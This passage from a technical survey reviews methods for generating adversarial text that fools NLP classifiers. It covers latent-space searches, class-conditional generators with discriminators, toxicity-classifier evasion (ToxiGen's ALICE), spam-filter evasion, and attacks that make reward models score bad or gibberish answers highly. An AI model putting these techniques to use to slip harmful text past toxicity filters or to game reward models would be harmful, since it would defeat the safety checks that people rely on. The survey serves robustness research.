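The first term penalises the inverter when mapping x to a vector and back does not return x. The second uses L to measure the difference between random vectors and those recovered from the generator's output. For text, x and G(z) in this formula stand for codes, because subtraction is not defined for sentences.

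### Searching outward from the original

With F as the target model, the adversarial sentence is

x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to F(G(z)) ≠ F(x).

The formula still includes a distance from the original, but measures it between vectors rather than with a word count or similarity score. The attack minimises this distance instead of capping it, much as *SSPAttack* does with its edits.

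The basic search tries 100 random vectors within 0.01 of I(x) and runs the target model on the resulting sentences. If the answer never changes, it tries 100 more at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and continues outward until some sentence gets a different answer. It returns the closest vector from that round that changed the answer. Finding a sentence 0.26 away takes 26 rounds, or 2,600 queries. A faster version, which starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, took about a quarter of the time. Both versions need only the target model's answers.

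### What the search found

Zhao and colleagues attacked three SNLI classifiers by changing the second sentence of each pair. The simplest classifier averages the word vectors, an LSTM processes the words in order, and a TreeLSTM also uses the grammatical structure. The distances below are averages over 1,260 test sentences. The human judgements come from a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question.

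| Target model | Accuracy on ordinary text | Average latent distance | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.0% | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

The search had to go farther from the original when the classifier was more accurate. The researchers propose using this distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available. The evidence for text comes from only three classifiers, although they found the same pattern among 80 classifiers of handwritten digits. The distances also depend on the generator, so 0.26 in one latent space can't be compared with 0.26 in another, whereas the number of changed words can be compared across experiments.

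Even 0.26 is a short distance. If each of the 100 numbers in z has a standard deviation of 1, two random vectors are typically about 14 apart, so the search covered less than 2% of the distance between unrelated sentences. Yet the judges found only 58% of the results similar to their originals. For the original "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the generator produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", but also "A man is playing with an elephant".

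The judges did not say what the correct labels were, and in the printed examples the classifier's new answer is sometimes right. One pair begins "The man walks among the large trees" and continues "The man is lost in the woods", which may or may not be true, so the correct label is neutral. The attack on the TreeLSTM changed the second sentence to "The man is lost in a bed", which the classifier labeled a contradiction, as most readers would. The attack on the LSTM changed it to "The man is crying in the woods", which the classifier wrongly labeled a contradiction. According to the printed labels, the simplest classifier was wrong about the original and became right when "in the woods" changed to "at the woods". The formula counts this as a success too, because it only requires the answer to change.

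Zhao and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small enough steps keep a sentence in its class. They observed that large steps sometimes change the class, and point out that large changes to pixels cause the same problem. Their comparison of classifiers can still hold, because a long search still indicates that the classifier is hard to fool. But the sentences from a long search are the least likely to be valid, and the best classifiers require the longest searches.

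The assumption mattered less in a test of Google Translate from English to German. The search was for English sentences with two verbs whose translations had only one. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", it found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation left out "eating". A reader can check the translation against the new English sentence itself, so the omission is an error however far that sentence has moved from the original.

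### An explicit radius around the input

In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) blame such changes of meaning partly on the latent space, which Zhao and colleagues had forced into a normal distribution that may fit the data poorly. Their attack learns the shape of the space from the data, using several versions of an encoder with different weights. A second set of encoders then learns to shift each vector slightly, along directions computed from the vectors of other sentences, so that the new vector should stay among those of natural sentences.

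The attack also limits the distance between the input x and the output x′:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

While x′ is outside this radius, training only pulls it back towards x. Once x′ is inside, training also rewards wrong answers from the target model. This method requires full access to the target model, but it replaces the random search. For text, the distance is between vectors that represent the sentences, so the radius keeps x′ similar to x only to the extent that those vectors capture similarity between sentences.

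Dia and colleagues compared 20 of their adversarial pairs from SNLI with 20 made by the earlier method against the TreeLSTM. People judged 83.7% of the new sentences semantically sound, compared with 79.6% of the earlier ones, and 60.4% similar to the originals, compared with 56.3%. Both differences are about four percentage points, or less than one sentence in 20. The researchers also picked the pairs by hand, and the two attacks targeted different models. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the radius preserved meaning better. For text, it reports no success rate, and it gives no value of ε, so readers can't tell how tight the limit was.

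Their examples also show that validity depends on the task. Of the 12 successes they print, 11 start from a contradiction. With the premise "Three dogs are searching for something outside", the attack changed "There are four dogs" to "There are five dogs". The new sentence still contradicts the premise, so the classifier was wrong to call it neutral. An entailment is easier to break. With the premise "A skier", the attack changed "Someone is skiing" to "Man is skiing". The skier may be a woman, so "neutral" is now correct. Six of the nine failures they print start from entailments. Hand-picked examples can't establish a rate, but when an attack changes a sentence's meaning, the original label will more often stay correct if it's one that many different sentences share.

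### A penalty for lost meaning

In *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) use the target model's probabilities as well as its answers. Their generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder and decoder learn to reproduce sentences while keeping the latent vectors close to a normal distribution. They built the encoder from BERT and the decoder from GPT-2, then trained both further on ordinary text from each dataset.

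The attack learns an average shift μ to add to the original's vector. In each round it draws 20 random shifts around μ, decodes the 20 resulting vectors, and queries the target model for its probabilities. It then moves μ towards the shifts that brought the model closer to an error. After 50 rounds it has used 1,000 queries.

The researchers argue that small latent changes keep sentences close to the original, but that nothing in this procedure forces the changes to be small enough to preserve meaning. They therefore add a penalty based on BERTScore, the word-by-word similarity score, and minimise

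max{0, log P(correct label) − log P(strongest rival)} + λ(1 − BERTScore).

They tested the penalty in attacks on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by varying λ from 0 (no penalty) to 2. As λ rose, attack success fell and USE similarity to the original rose. They plotted this trade-off and settled on values of 0.5 and 1. A separate comparison of search methods supposedly leaves out the penalty, but its figures for their own search are identical to those of the full attack, so they can't be used to measure the penalty's effect.

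A penalty is also weaker than a limit. Suppose the target model gives the original's correct label a probability of 99% and the only other label 1%. The first term is then log 99, or about 4.6. With λ = 1, a sentence that fools the model but has a BERTScore of only 0.5 has a total of 0.5, far below the original's 4.6, so the attack would select it over the original. The penalty matters most when the attack chooses among sentences that already fool the model.

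The shifts may not be small either. The random part has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, the same as the normal distribution towards which VAE training pulls the vectors. If the vectors follow that distribution, the random part alone is about 70% as long as the typical distance between the vectors of two unrelated sentences. The attack would then depend largely on the penalty to preserve the meaning.

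With BERT as the target model, the full attack still did better than a GAN-based attack of the kind Zhao and colleagues introduced.

| Dataset | GAN-based attack: success, USE similarity | VAE with penalty: success, USE similarity |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 70.2%, 0.62 | 81.2%, 0.72 |
| IMDB | 44.6%, 0.51 | 62.2%, 0.65 |
| Yelp | 38.6%, 0.48 | 66.9%, 0.71 |

Moraffah and Liu attribute the GAN's lower similarity to instability, which may let a slight change in the latent vector alter the meaning drastically. But the attacks also differ in their decoders, search methods and penalties, any of which could be the cause instead. Measuring similarity with USE instead of BERTScore was sensible because the attack had optimised BERTScore. But no human readers checked the meaning or the labels, and Morris had already found that both metrics could give high similarity scores when a word was replaced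 with its antonym.

The evidence on fluency is better. On IMDB, the new attack's sentences had an average perplexity of 99, compared with 137 for the GAN-based attack, and the new attack added fewer grammatical errors. However, the perplexity comparison favours the new attack, because GPT-2 computed the perplexity and is also the basis of the attack's decoder.

### Whether a small step keeps the meaning

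The argument for latent search is that neighbouring vectors give sentences with similar meanings. But no text generator can keep the change in meaning within a fixed multiple of the step's length everywhere in the space. If the decoder always writes its most probable sentence, the space divides into regions, one for each sentence. A step within a region leaves the output unchanged, while a step across a border changes it, however small the step. Dia and colleagues saw both effects. Small shifts often left the sentence unchanged, and large ones could turn it into nonsense.

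A generator could still have the weaker property that sentences in adjacent regions mean nearly the same thing. But some adjacent regions must have different correct labels, because any path from a favourable review to an unfavourable one crosses a border where the label changes. Originals near such a border are a short step from a sentence with a different label.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure even the weaker property. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, studied adversarial autoencoders, which learn to reproduce sentences while a second network pushes their vectors towards a chosen distribution. They assumed that the decoder's probabilities change smoothly, with

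|log p(x|z₁) − log p(x|z₂)| ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖

for every sentence x. If L = 10 and the step is 0.1 long, a sentence with a probability of 90% at z₁ still has at least 33% at z₂. The remaining 67% can go to sentences with any meaning that were unlikely at z₁, provided that each one's probability rises by no more than a factor of e ≈ 2.7. There are enough unlikely sentences for this to be a loose restriction.

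They then proved that a powerful enough model can reproduce the training sentences equally well under any one-to-one assignment of those sentences to a given set of vectors. Swapping the vectors of two unrelated sentences does not make reproduction worse, because the training objective treats sentences as separate symbols and never compares them. In an experiment with five clusters of artificial sequences, the autoencoder reproduced every sequence perfectly but mixed the clusters together in its latent space.

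The theorem allows disorder but doesn't prove that real models are disordered. Shen and colleagues therefore took sentences from Yelp reviews, found each one's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance, and checked how many were also neighbours in the latent space. For ARAE, the model on which Zhao and colleagues built their attack, the share was below 1%. This is a reason for caution about that attack but not a direct test of it, because the attack used a modified encoder, different data and an additional inverter. Edit distance is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

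Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for sudden jumps in the output of five VAEs. Their program moved through the latent space in tiny steps, divided the change in the decoder's output by the length of each step, and marked unusually large ratios as holes. In one region about 0.1 wide, in a space more than 5 wide, it found over 200 holes along 85 paths. In a model trained on SNLI, neighbouring vectors decoded to "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". A hole is an outlier among the measured steps, so the count depends partly on where the researchers set the threshold.

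A naturalness limit would rule out few of these jumps. For the simplest VAE trained on SNLI, sentences generated from holes had an average perplexity of 1,569, compared with 1,529 for sentences generated from just beside them. Both were usually grammatical, but they were unrelated to each other.

### Opposite labels in an orderly space

Shen and colleagues made the space more orderly by deleting words at random from each training sentence and having the model restore the original. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this task favours giving similar sentences nearby vectors. In the test on Yelp, the new model kept about 1.5 to 2 times as many neighbours as the plain autoencoder. The order comes from small edits, so distance in this space has some of the same faults as an edit limit. For example, deleting "never" from "I will never come back" gives "I will come back", so the training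 encourages the model to place these two sentences close together despite their opposite meanings.

Another experiment shows how easily a sentence's label can change in such a space. The researchers averaged the vectors of 100 favourable sentences and those of 100 unfavourable ones, and called the difference between the two averages v. They then added or subtracted multiples of v to reverse the sentiment of other sentences, and used a classifier to measure how often this worked.

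| Size of the shift | Sentiment reversed, plain autoencoder | Sentiment reversed, trained to restore words |
|---|---|---|
| v | 7.2% | 36.2% |
| 1.5v | 25.1% | 73.6% |
| 2v | 57.5% | 91.8% |

In one example, subtracting v changed "will come back again" to "will never come back again" and left the rest of the sentence intact. A more orderly space made it easier to change the correct label. Nothing in a latent search prevents such a shift, which may be one of the quickest ways to change an accurate sentiment classifier's prediction.

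### Rare sentences

The inverter's objective is an average over the training data. If a kind of sentence makes up one in 100,000 examples, errors in reconstructing it have almost no effect on that average. The inverter may then give a rare sentence the vector of a more common one, so the search starts from the wrong place. The generator also can't produce words outside its vocabulary, which had about 11,000 words in the attack by Dia and colleagues.

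In one example, Shen and colleagues shifted the vector of "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" to put the sentence into the past tense. ARAE kept the present tense and changed "hookah lounge" to "25th lounge", while the plain autoencoder changed it to "brooklyn lounge". Only the model trained to restore deleted words both changed the tense and kept the word "hookah".

More training data may not solve the problem if the data also cover more subjects. Li and colleagues trained the same VAEs on 100,000 sentences from Yelp, 100,000 from SNLI and 1.13 million from Wikipedia. For the simplest model, sentences from outside the holes had an average perplexity of 386 for Yelp, 1,529 for SNLI and 2,357 for Wikipedia. They suspect that the range of topics matters more than the number of sentences. That would be consistent with the model having too few examples of each topic. This evidence is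 indirect, because they did not test rare sentences separately, and the language model that computed the perplexity may simply be worse at predicting captions and encyclopaedia text than reviews.

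## Generators that write sentences of a chosen class without an original

An attack that searches near an original sentence keeps the original's label, which even one small change can make wrong. If a generator writes sentences of a requested class instead, that class could serve as the label. Ren and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They requested a negative review, for example, and the attack succeeded if the target model classified it as positive. The attack has no limit on edits or changes in meaning, because there is no original to compare the review with.

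They dropped the original mainly because an attacker who alters existing texts has to collect labelled texts first, and flooding a system that monitors public opinion would take a great many. A trained generator can write as many texts as the attacker wants.

The idea of generating adversarial examples without an original came from work on images. Song and colleagues left their generator unchanged and searched for a random vector that made it produce an adversarial image. According to *AT-GAN* (2019), the search had to keep the vector near its starting point, keep an auxiliary classifier confident in the requested class, and make the target model confident in another class. Song and colleagues explain that without the first requirement, the search might return the same image every time. *AT-GAN* warns that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic to people.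 *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) instead trained the generator itself to fool the target model, with a success rate of 80%. Ren and colleagues train a text generator in the same way.

### A generator that takes a class label

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder reads a review x and computes two lists of numbers, an average μ and a spread σ. The program then draws a list of random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

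z = μ + σ ∘ ε,

where ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The decoder receives z and a vector c for the requested class, and writes a review one word at a time. Training minimises

L_VAE = −E[log p(x|z, c)] + α KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term, −E[log p(x|z, c)], is small when the decoder gives the original review a high probability. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution of vectors, q(z|x), is from the standard normal distribution p(z). Without it, the encoder would learn to make σ almost zero and give each review its own isolated point, and the decoder would probably not have been trained on vectors near a randomly drawn one. The KL term discourages this, so after training an attacker can discard the encoder, draw z at random, choose a class and get a new review.

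The decoder can also learn to ignore z and predict each word from the previous ones. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues gradually raise α from 0 to 1 and randomly remove words from the decoder's input during training.

### Adding the target model and the discriminators

A second loss rewards the generator for fooling the target model. If x′ is the generated review and yₜ the wrong answer the attacker wants,

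L_adv = −E[log P_target(yₜ|x′)].

This loss is 0 when the target model is certain of the wrong answer and 4.6 when it gives that answer a probability of 1%. To reduce the loss, the program calculates how small changes in the generator's output would affect the target model, which requires full access to that model. But words can't change by small amounts, and *Adversarial Text Generation Without Reinforcement Learning* (2018) names this as the main obstacle to training GANs on text. Ren and colleagues therefore use an approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. During training, the generator passes on a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of a single word, and the weights can change by small amounts.

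They expected a generator with only these two losses to write reviews that people would usually not assign to the requested class. They therefore added a discriminator for each class, a small network that learns to distinguish real reviews of that class from generated ones. For class k, the loss is

L_disc,k = E[log Dₖ(x)] + E[log(1 − Dₖ(x′))],

where Dₖ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a review is real. The discriminator learns to raise this value and the generator learns to lower it. If the discriminator gives real reviews 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the value is −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives every review 0.5, the value is −1.39. The more usual design, which *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes, has one discriminator that receives the class label as an extra input.

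The generator's full loss is

L_joint = L_VAE + φ L_adv + Σₖ L_disc,k,

where φ sets the weight of fooling the target model.

Training begins with the autoencoder and the target model, which both learn from labelled reviews. The target model is TextCNN, a convolutional network that was common in industry, and it stays fixed from then on. In each round, the generator rewrites a batch of real reviews from each class using that class's vector. The program updates the discriminators to separate the real reviews from the rewritten ones, then updates the generator to reduce the joint loss. The rounds continue until training settles. Only the finished generator works without real reviews.

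### Success and validity

Ren and colleagues used two datasets, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The latter has 10,662 short reviews, and other papers call it MR. Before the autoencoder was trained to fool TextCNN, TextCNN misclassified 10.3% of its reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. Many of these reviews were closer to neutral, and TextCNN classified them without much confidence, so some of the errors were probably reasonable readings of vague text.

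The full method raised these rates to over 90%. The researchers also trained a version without discriminators. To measure validity, they checked 100 generated reviews per setting by hand. The last column of the table is success multiplied by validity, which estimates the share of generated reviews that both fool TextCNN and belong to the requested class.

| Dataset and training | Attack success | Validity | Success × validity |
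|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, with discriminators | 90.2% | 75% | 68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, without discriminators | 94.1% | 15% | 14% |
| IMDB, with discriminators | 93.9% | 73% | 69% |
| IMDB, without discriminators | 94.3% | 12% | 11% |

Multiplying the two rates assumes that valid reviews fool TextCNN as often as invalid ones do. This may well be false, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. On Rotten Tomatoes, the share of generated reviews that are both valid and fool TextCNN must lie between 65% and 75% with discriminators and between 9% and 15% without them. The paper's definition of validity also requires TextCNN to be wrong, so the validity column may already be the combined rate. That would help explain why the plain autoencoder, which wasn't trained to fool anything, scored far lower on validity.

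On any of these readings, the discriminators at least quadrupled the yield of usable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, even though the success rate was higher without them. With 100 reviews per setting, the margin of error on 75% is about nine percentage points, far less than the 60-point gap. The paper doesn't report how many people judged the reviews or whether they knew which version produced each one.

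About a quarter of the reviews were still invalid. Changing an original can also produce invalid texts. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) applied more than 20 existing attacks to detectors of toxic language and found many invalid texts among the 940,000 results. Results for images can be much better. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), three people judged each of 4,800 adversarial images of scenes and objects, and the majority agreed with the intended class for 99.2% of them. But half of those images stayed very close to a starting image, so they aren't fairly comparable to reviews written without an original.

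Another way to keep the label correct is to change only something that shouldn't affect it. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes the kind of product a review describes, which should not change its sentiment. This method relies on somebody knowing which attributes are irrelevant to the label, whereas Ren and colleagues rely on labelled examples.

### Why class labels matter

Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a positive review that TextCNN will classify as negative. The easiest solution is to write a review that really is negative. Ren and colleagues say validity is low without discriminators because the generator only has to add a few words such as "bad".

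The reconstruction term does little to prevent this because it depends only on the probability the decoder assigns to the correct word. Like an edit limit, it penalises a shift from "good" to "great" as much as a shift from "good" to "bad".

A discriminator trained on positive reviews can tell the difference. If the generator writes a review x with probability q(x) when asked for class y, the best possible discriminator gives that review a score of

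D(x) = p(x|y) / (p(x|y) + q(x)).

In the earlier example with invented probabilities, "the film is a mess" has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ among all reviews but only 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ among positive ones. If the generator writes it with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ when asked for a positive review, a discriminator trained on all reviews would give it a 50% chance of being real, which means it can't distinguish the sentence from real text. A discriminator trained on positive reviews would give it about a 4% chance.

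Training on class-labelled text therefore penalises the easy solution, which unlabelled text allows. The generator does best by writing positive reviews that TextCNN misclassifies, perhaps "there isn't a dull minute in it". The class distribution p(x|y) thus serves as a limit on meaning, protecting the label without requiring the review to keep the meaning of any particular original.

The protection is imperfect. The discriminators rely on an estimate of p(x|y), which for Rotten Tomatoes comes from only about 4,000 reviews per class. They add a penalty rather than a hard limit, so a large enough φ can outweigh it. The discriminator for positive reviews is also never trained on real negative ones, so it learns to reject negative text only after the generator starts to write it.

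### What the experiment leaves open

Wrong labels were one problem without discriminators, and the paper's fluency scores suggest that poor fluency was another. Ren and colleagues report a "perplexity" of 2.79 with discriminators and 7.32 without them on Rotten Tomatoes, and 2.88 and 7.41 on IMDB. According to their formula, these numbers are the average of −log p per word, and the usual perplexity is the exponential of that average. If they used natural logarithms, removing the discriminators raised the usual perplexity from about 16 to 1,500 on Rotten Tomatoes and from about 18 to 1,650 on IMDB.

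An ordinary negative review should be about as predictable as a positive one, so an increase of this size suggests that many of the reviews were barely readable, which would also make them invalid. The discriminators may have improved validity both by keeping the text natural and by keeping it in the right class, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Ren and colleagues did not test a single discriminator trained on all reviews without class labels. If such a discriminator had restored fluency but left validity low, the rest of the improvement would have come from the labels. Their results therefore show that adversarial training against labelled data helped a great deal, but not how much of the benefit came from the labels.

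The results count against the simpler claim that a generator trained on natural text will keep its output close to such text. The version without discriminators had learned from the same labelled reviews, and its loss still included the reconstruction term, but training it to fool TextCNN ruined most of its output.

The test also covered only one two-class task and one target model, whose design was already old in 2020. The paper does not give the value of φ used in the comparison with and without discriminators.

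### An unlimited supply of training data

The generator can also rewrite a given review, which allows a comparison with older attacks. It fooled TextCNN on 87.1% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews this way, compared with 85.1% for TextBugger, which misspells words or replaces them with synonyms. The generator took 0.014 seconds per review and TextBugger took 0.05. But training the generator took about an hour, so it saves time overall only after about 100,000 reviews.

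Generated text is less varied than its volume suggests. Ren and colleagues generated a million reviews and counted a review as unique if no other review contained more than about 80% of its four-word sequences. Just over 70% met this standard, so the rest may have been near-copies of one another.

The researchers then added generated reviews to the classifier's training data, 4,000 for Rotten Tomatoes and 8,000 for IMDB. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same. Accuracy on new adversarial reviews from the same generator rose from 0% to over 90%.

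The second figure looks too high. If only 75% of the adversarial reviews belong to the requested class, a classifier that always agreed with human readers would score 75%, because the test counts the requested class as the right answer. If the reported validity is already the combined rate, that classifier would score about 83%. A classifier that scores over 90% has probably learned some of the wrong labels too, perhaps by recognising patterns in the generator's output, though validity may have been higher at the values of φ used here. The researchers did not test the retrained classifier on another attack, which would have shown whether it had become more robust in general.

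The unlimited supply had a clearer benefit. An attack that rewrites the 8,000 training reviews needs a high success rate to produce enough adversarial examples, and this requires a large φ, which makes the text less fluent. A generator that needs no original can use a small φ, because the attacker can discard the reviews that fail and generate more. At similar accuracy on held-out adversarial reviews, the generator produced more fluent training data.

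### Language models with a classifier in the loop

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with and without class discriminators on a current language model. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that adversarial methods for language models now focus on robustness and alignment instead of generating text from scratch. Most attacks on classifiers still start from an original text, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* and *From Insight to Exploit*.

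*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test on a classifier. It used the language model GPT-3 to write toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and requested a class by showing GPT-3 five example sentences. Its attack, ALICE, then chose each next word by adding, with equal weight, the log probability of the word under GPT-3 and the log probability of the wrong class under a toxicity classifier called HateBERT. The examples in the prompt stand in for the class distribution, and there is no discriminator.

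The researchers compared ALICE with ordinary sampling from GPT-3, once on the same 125 prompts and once on 8,960 statements from different prompts.

| Measure | Ordinary sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts: statements that fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Same prompts: toxic requests that readers judged toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Different prompts: toxic statements that fooled HateBERT | 26.9% | 59.0% |
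| Different prompts: toxic requests that readers judged toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |

On the same prompts, ALICE fooled the classifier more often, but readers agreed less often that the statements meant to be toxic were toxic. This would be expected if the easiest way to make a toxic statement look harmless is to write a harmless one. Hartvigsen and colleagues present the effect as a way to make a language model's output less harmful. When the prompts requested harmless statements, agreement fell only slightly, from 95.2% to 92.1%.

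When both methods used the same prompts, readers confirmed 42 of 62 toxic requests with ordinary sampling and 25 with ALICE. The larger sample shows the opposite pattern, but there the two methods had different prompts, which could account for the difference in toxicity. The comparison on the same prompts avoids this problem but is small. ALICE also searches for probable sentences, whereas ordinary sampling picks words more randomly, so neither comparison isolates the effect of HateBERT. The statements from ALICE had an average perplexity of 24 under GPT-2, compared with 105 for ordinary sampling.

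*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) uses a design much like that of Ren and colleagues. It has a separate generator for each kind of toxic text and one discriminator that distinguishes the kinds from each other, from neutral text and from generated text. The generators learn to produce sentences that differ from neutral ones but still resemble real toxic ones. They aren't trained to fool a target model.

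These two aims conflict, just as fooling a classifier conflicts with matching the data. The researchers found that either loss could dominate at different stages of training, which makes a fixed weight such as φ hard to choose, so they alternate between the losses. To test the generated text, they replaced half of a classifier's real training data with it. BERT's average score across four datasets was 55.2, compared with 53.2 when it was trained only on the remaining real data. This is evidence that the generated text was useful for training, but it doesn't show that the text was valid, because no human readers checked the labels.

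### Bad answers that score well

The clearest recent parallel comes from reward models, which developers use to train chat models and which predict how much people would like an answer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write adversarial answers, which are bad answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model wrote them in response to given prompts, without an original answer to alter.

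If the attacker trains only for a high score, the easiest solution is to write a good answer. The researchers therefore used a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Once an answer scores above a threshold under the target model R₁, the attack maximises

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. Below the threshold, the attack just tries to raise R₁. Four people who didn't know which method had produced each answer then judged 50 pairs of answers per method. An attack succeeded if the target model preferred the answer that people considered worse.

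| Target reward model | Training for a high score alone | Training with a second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 79% |

Generators trained only for a high score often gave good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced the attack's success rate from 92.9% to 16.4% in a test where another reward model replaced the human judges. Two models can score an answer differently even when both scores are high, so the attack has to give a large weight to getting a low score from the second model.

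The second reward model thus does part of the discriminators' job, since it penalises output that deserves the score the target gives it. But it doesn't keep the text natural. The successful answers included some that had no punctuation, repeated the prompt, or had nonsense in the middle. They were valid because they were bad answers, and being unlike ordinary text helped to make them bad. Nonsense can be a valid example of a bad answer, but not of a negative film review, which has to remain recognisable as a film review.

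In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the remaining pressure towards natural language and found complete gibberish that leading reward models scored above good answers.

The method of Bukharin and colleagues still depends on the second reward model being right. If both reward models make the same mistake, nothing steers the attack toward that answer. Replacing human judges with language models is also risky. People counted 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, but Meta's Llama 405B counted only 24%.

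## Paraphrase models trained to fool a classifier

The generator that Ren and colleagues built had to learn to write reviews and to fool TextCNN at the same time. A paraphrase model has already learned from pairs of sentences how to reword a text without changing its meaning, so the attacker only has to steer it towards rewordings that the target model misclassifies. But if the attacker steers it too hard, its outputs are no longer paraphrases.

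### Rewarding wrong answers

The attacker gives the model an original x, and the model writes a paraphrase x′. A program runs the target model on x′ and computes a reward r, which rises as the target model becomes less confident of the correct label. It then adjusts the paraphrase model so that sentences with a high reward become more likely. This is reinforcement learning. One simple version minimises

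L = −(r − b) log π(x′|x),

where π(x′|x) is the probability that the model writes x′, and the baseline b is the average reward for paraphrases of the same original. If b is 4, a paraphrase that earns 7 becomes more likely and one that earns 2 becomes less likely.

This method avoids the main obstacle to training GANs on text because it doesn't need to compute how a tiny change to a word would affect the target model. It needs the target model's confidence but not its weights. After training, the paraphrase model can write dozens of candidates at once, whereas a word-replacement attack has to start a new search for every sentence.

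If the reward depends only on the target model, the paraphrase model can increase it by rewriting a text so that the correct label changes, much as Ren and colleagues' generator did without discriminators. Researchers therefore penalize the model for moving away from the original paraphrase model, check each sentence, or do both.

### The KL penalty

The penalty compares the trained model π with ρ, a copy of the model from before the attack training. Its size depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

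D_KL = E[log π(x′|x) − log ρ(x′|x)],

where the average runs over the paraphrases that the trained model writes. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model writes sentences that the starting model would rarely have written. Training maximises the average of r minus β D_KL, and β sets the price of drifting.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on β. The original is "The plot drags and the acting is poor", and the starting model can write only three paraphrases. If training finds the best possible balance, the probability of each paraphrase is proportional to ρ(x′|x) exp(r/β).

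| Paraphrase | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story is slow and the actors are weak. | 0 | 90% | 84% | 40% | 2% |
| The story takes its time and the cast struggles. | 0.5 | 9.9% | 15% | 53% | 39% |
| The plot moves fast and the acting is superb. | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 59% |

With β = 1, training barely changes the model. With β = 0.2, the model usually writes the second sentence, which is still negative but makes the classifier less sure. With β = 0.1, it usually writes the third, which has the wrong label. The penalty is a soft limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh it for any sentence that the starting model could have written.

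A low KL divergence (D_KL) from the starting model limits how often the trained model can change the correct label. Suppose the starting model changes it in 1% of its paraphrases. The trained model can then change it in at most about 8% if D_KL is 0.1, and about 36% if D_KL is 1. Keeping only the sentences that fool the target model usually raises the share with changed labels further.

The starting model's training data determine which changes are penalized least. The penalty is small for rewordings that were common in the training pairs and larger for unusual ones, even if they are equally faithful. If many of the pairs were not true paraphrases, the starting model has learned those mistakes too, and the penalty will not discourage them.

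### A similarity judge without a KL penalty

An early attempt, *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017), did without this penalty. It trained a network to rewrite spam emails so that a spam filter would accept them. The network had learned to reproduce emails, not to paraphrase them. The filter weighed each word separately, ignoring word order, and classified 96.0% of ordinary emails correctly.

To preserve the meaning, Wong added a judge J, a second network that turns an email into a vector. The judge had learned to reproduce emails without being told which were spam, so she expected it to measure similarity more impartially than the filter would. The reward was

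r = λ P(not spam|x′) + (1 − λ) cos(J(x), J(x′)),

with λ between 0.5 and 0.95.

Even the lowest value of λ gives the judge too little influence. If the network copies a spam message exactly, the similarity is 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If it writes unrelated text that the filter classifies as not spam with full confidence, the reward is 0.5 plus half the similarity score, so the unrelated text earns more whenever that score is above zero. With λ = 0.95, the copy earns about 0.05 and the unrelated text at least 0.95.

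The network found some reasonable replacements. For example, it changed an offer of "free life insurance quotes" to "your online insurance quotes". This raised the filter's probability that the message was legitimate about thirteenfold, but only to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Most of the printed rewrites also stayed far below the 50% needed to fool the filter. As training went on, the network began stringing together words typical of the company whose emails made up the legitimate half of the data, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda". The filter accepted these strings, and the judge's penalty was too small to prevent them.

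Wong also trained the network on the 171 spam messages that the filter was least sure about. One rewrite raised the probability of "not spam" from 0.8% to 98.4%, but it included the phrase "president president ceo". In every experiment the network ended up repeating a few meaningless words within one to four passes through the data, so Wong could not measure a success rate.

The missing KL penalty may have contributed to this collapse, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The network was also small, had learned from only about 27,000 emails, and rarely found a rewrite that earned much reward.

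### A reward that depends on every check

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Roth and colleagues, starts from a stronger model, a version of the language model T5 that had already learned to paraphrase. It combines the KL penalty with checks that a sentence must pass to earn anything. The reward is

r = max(0, min(10, 35 δ V)),

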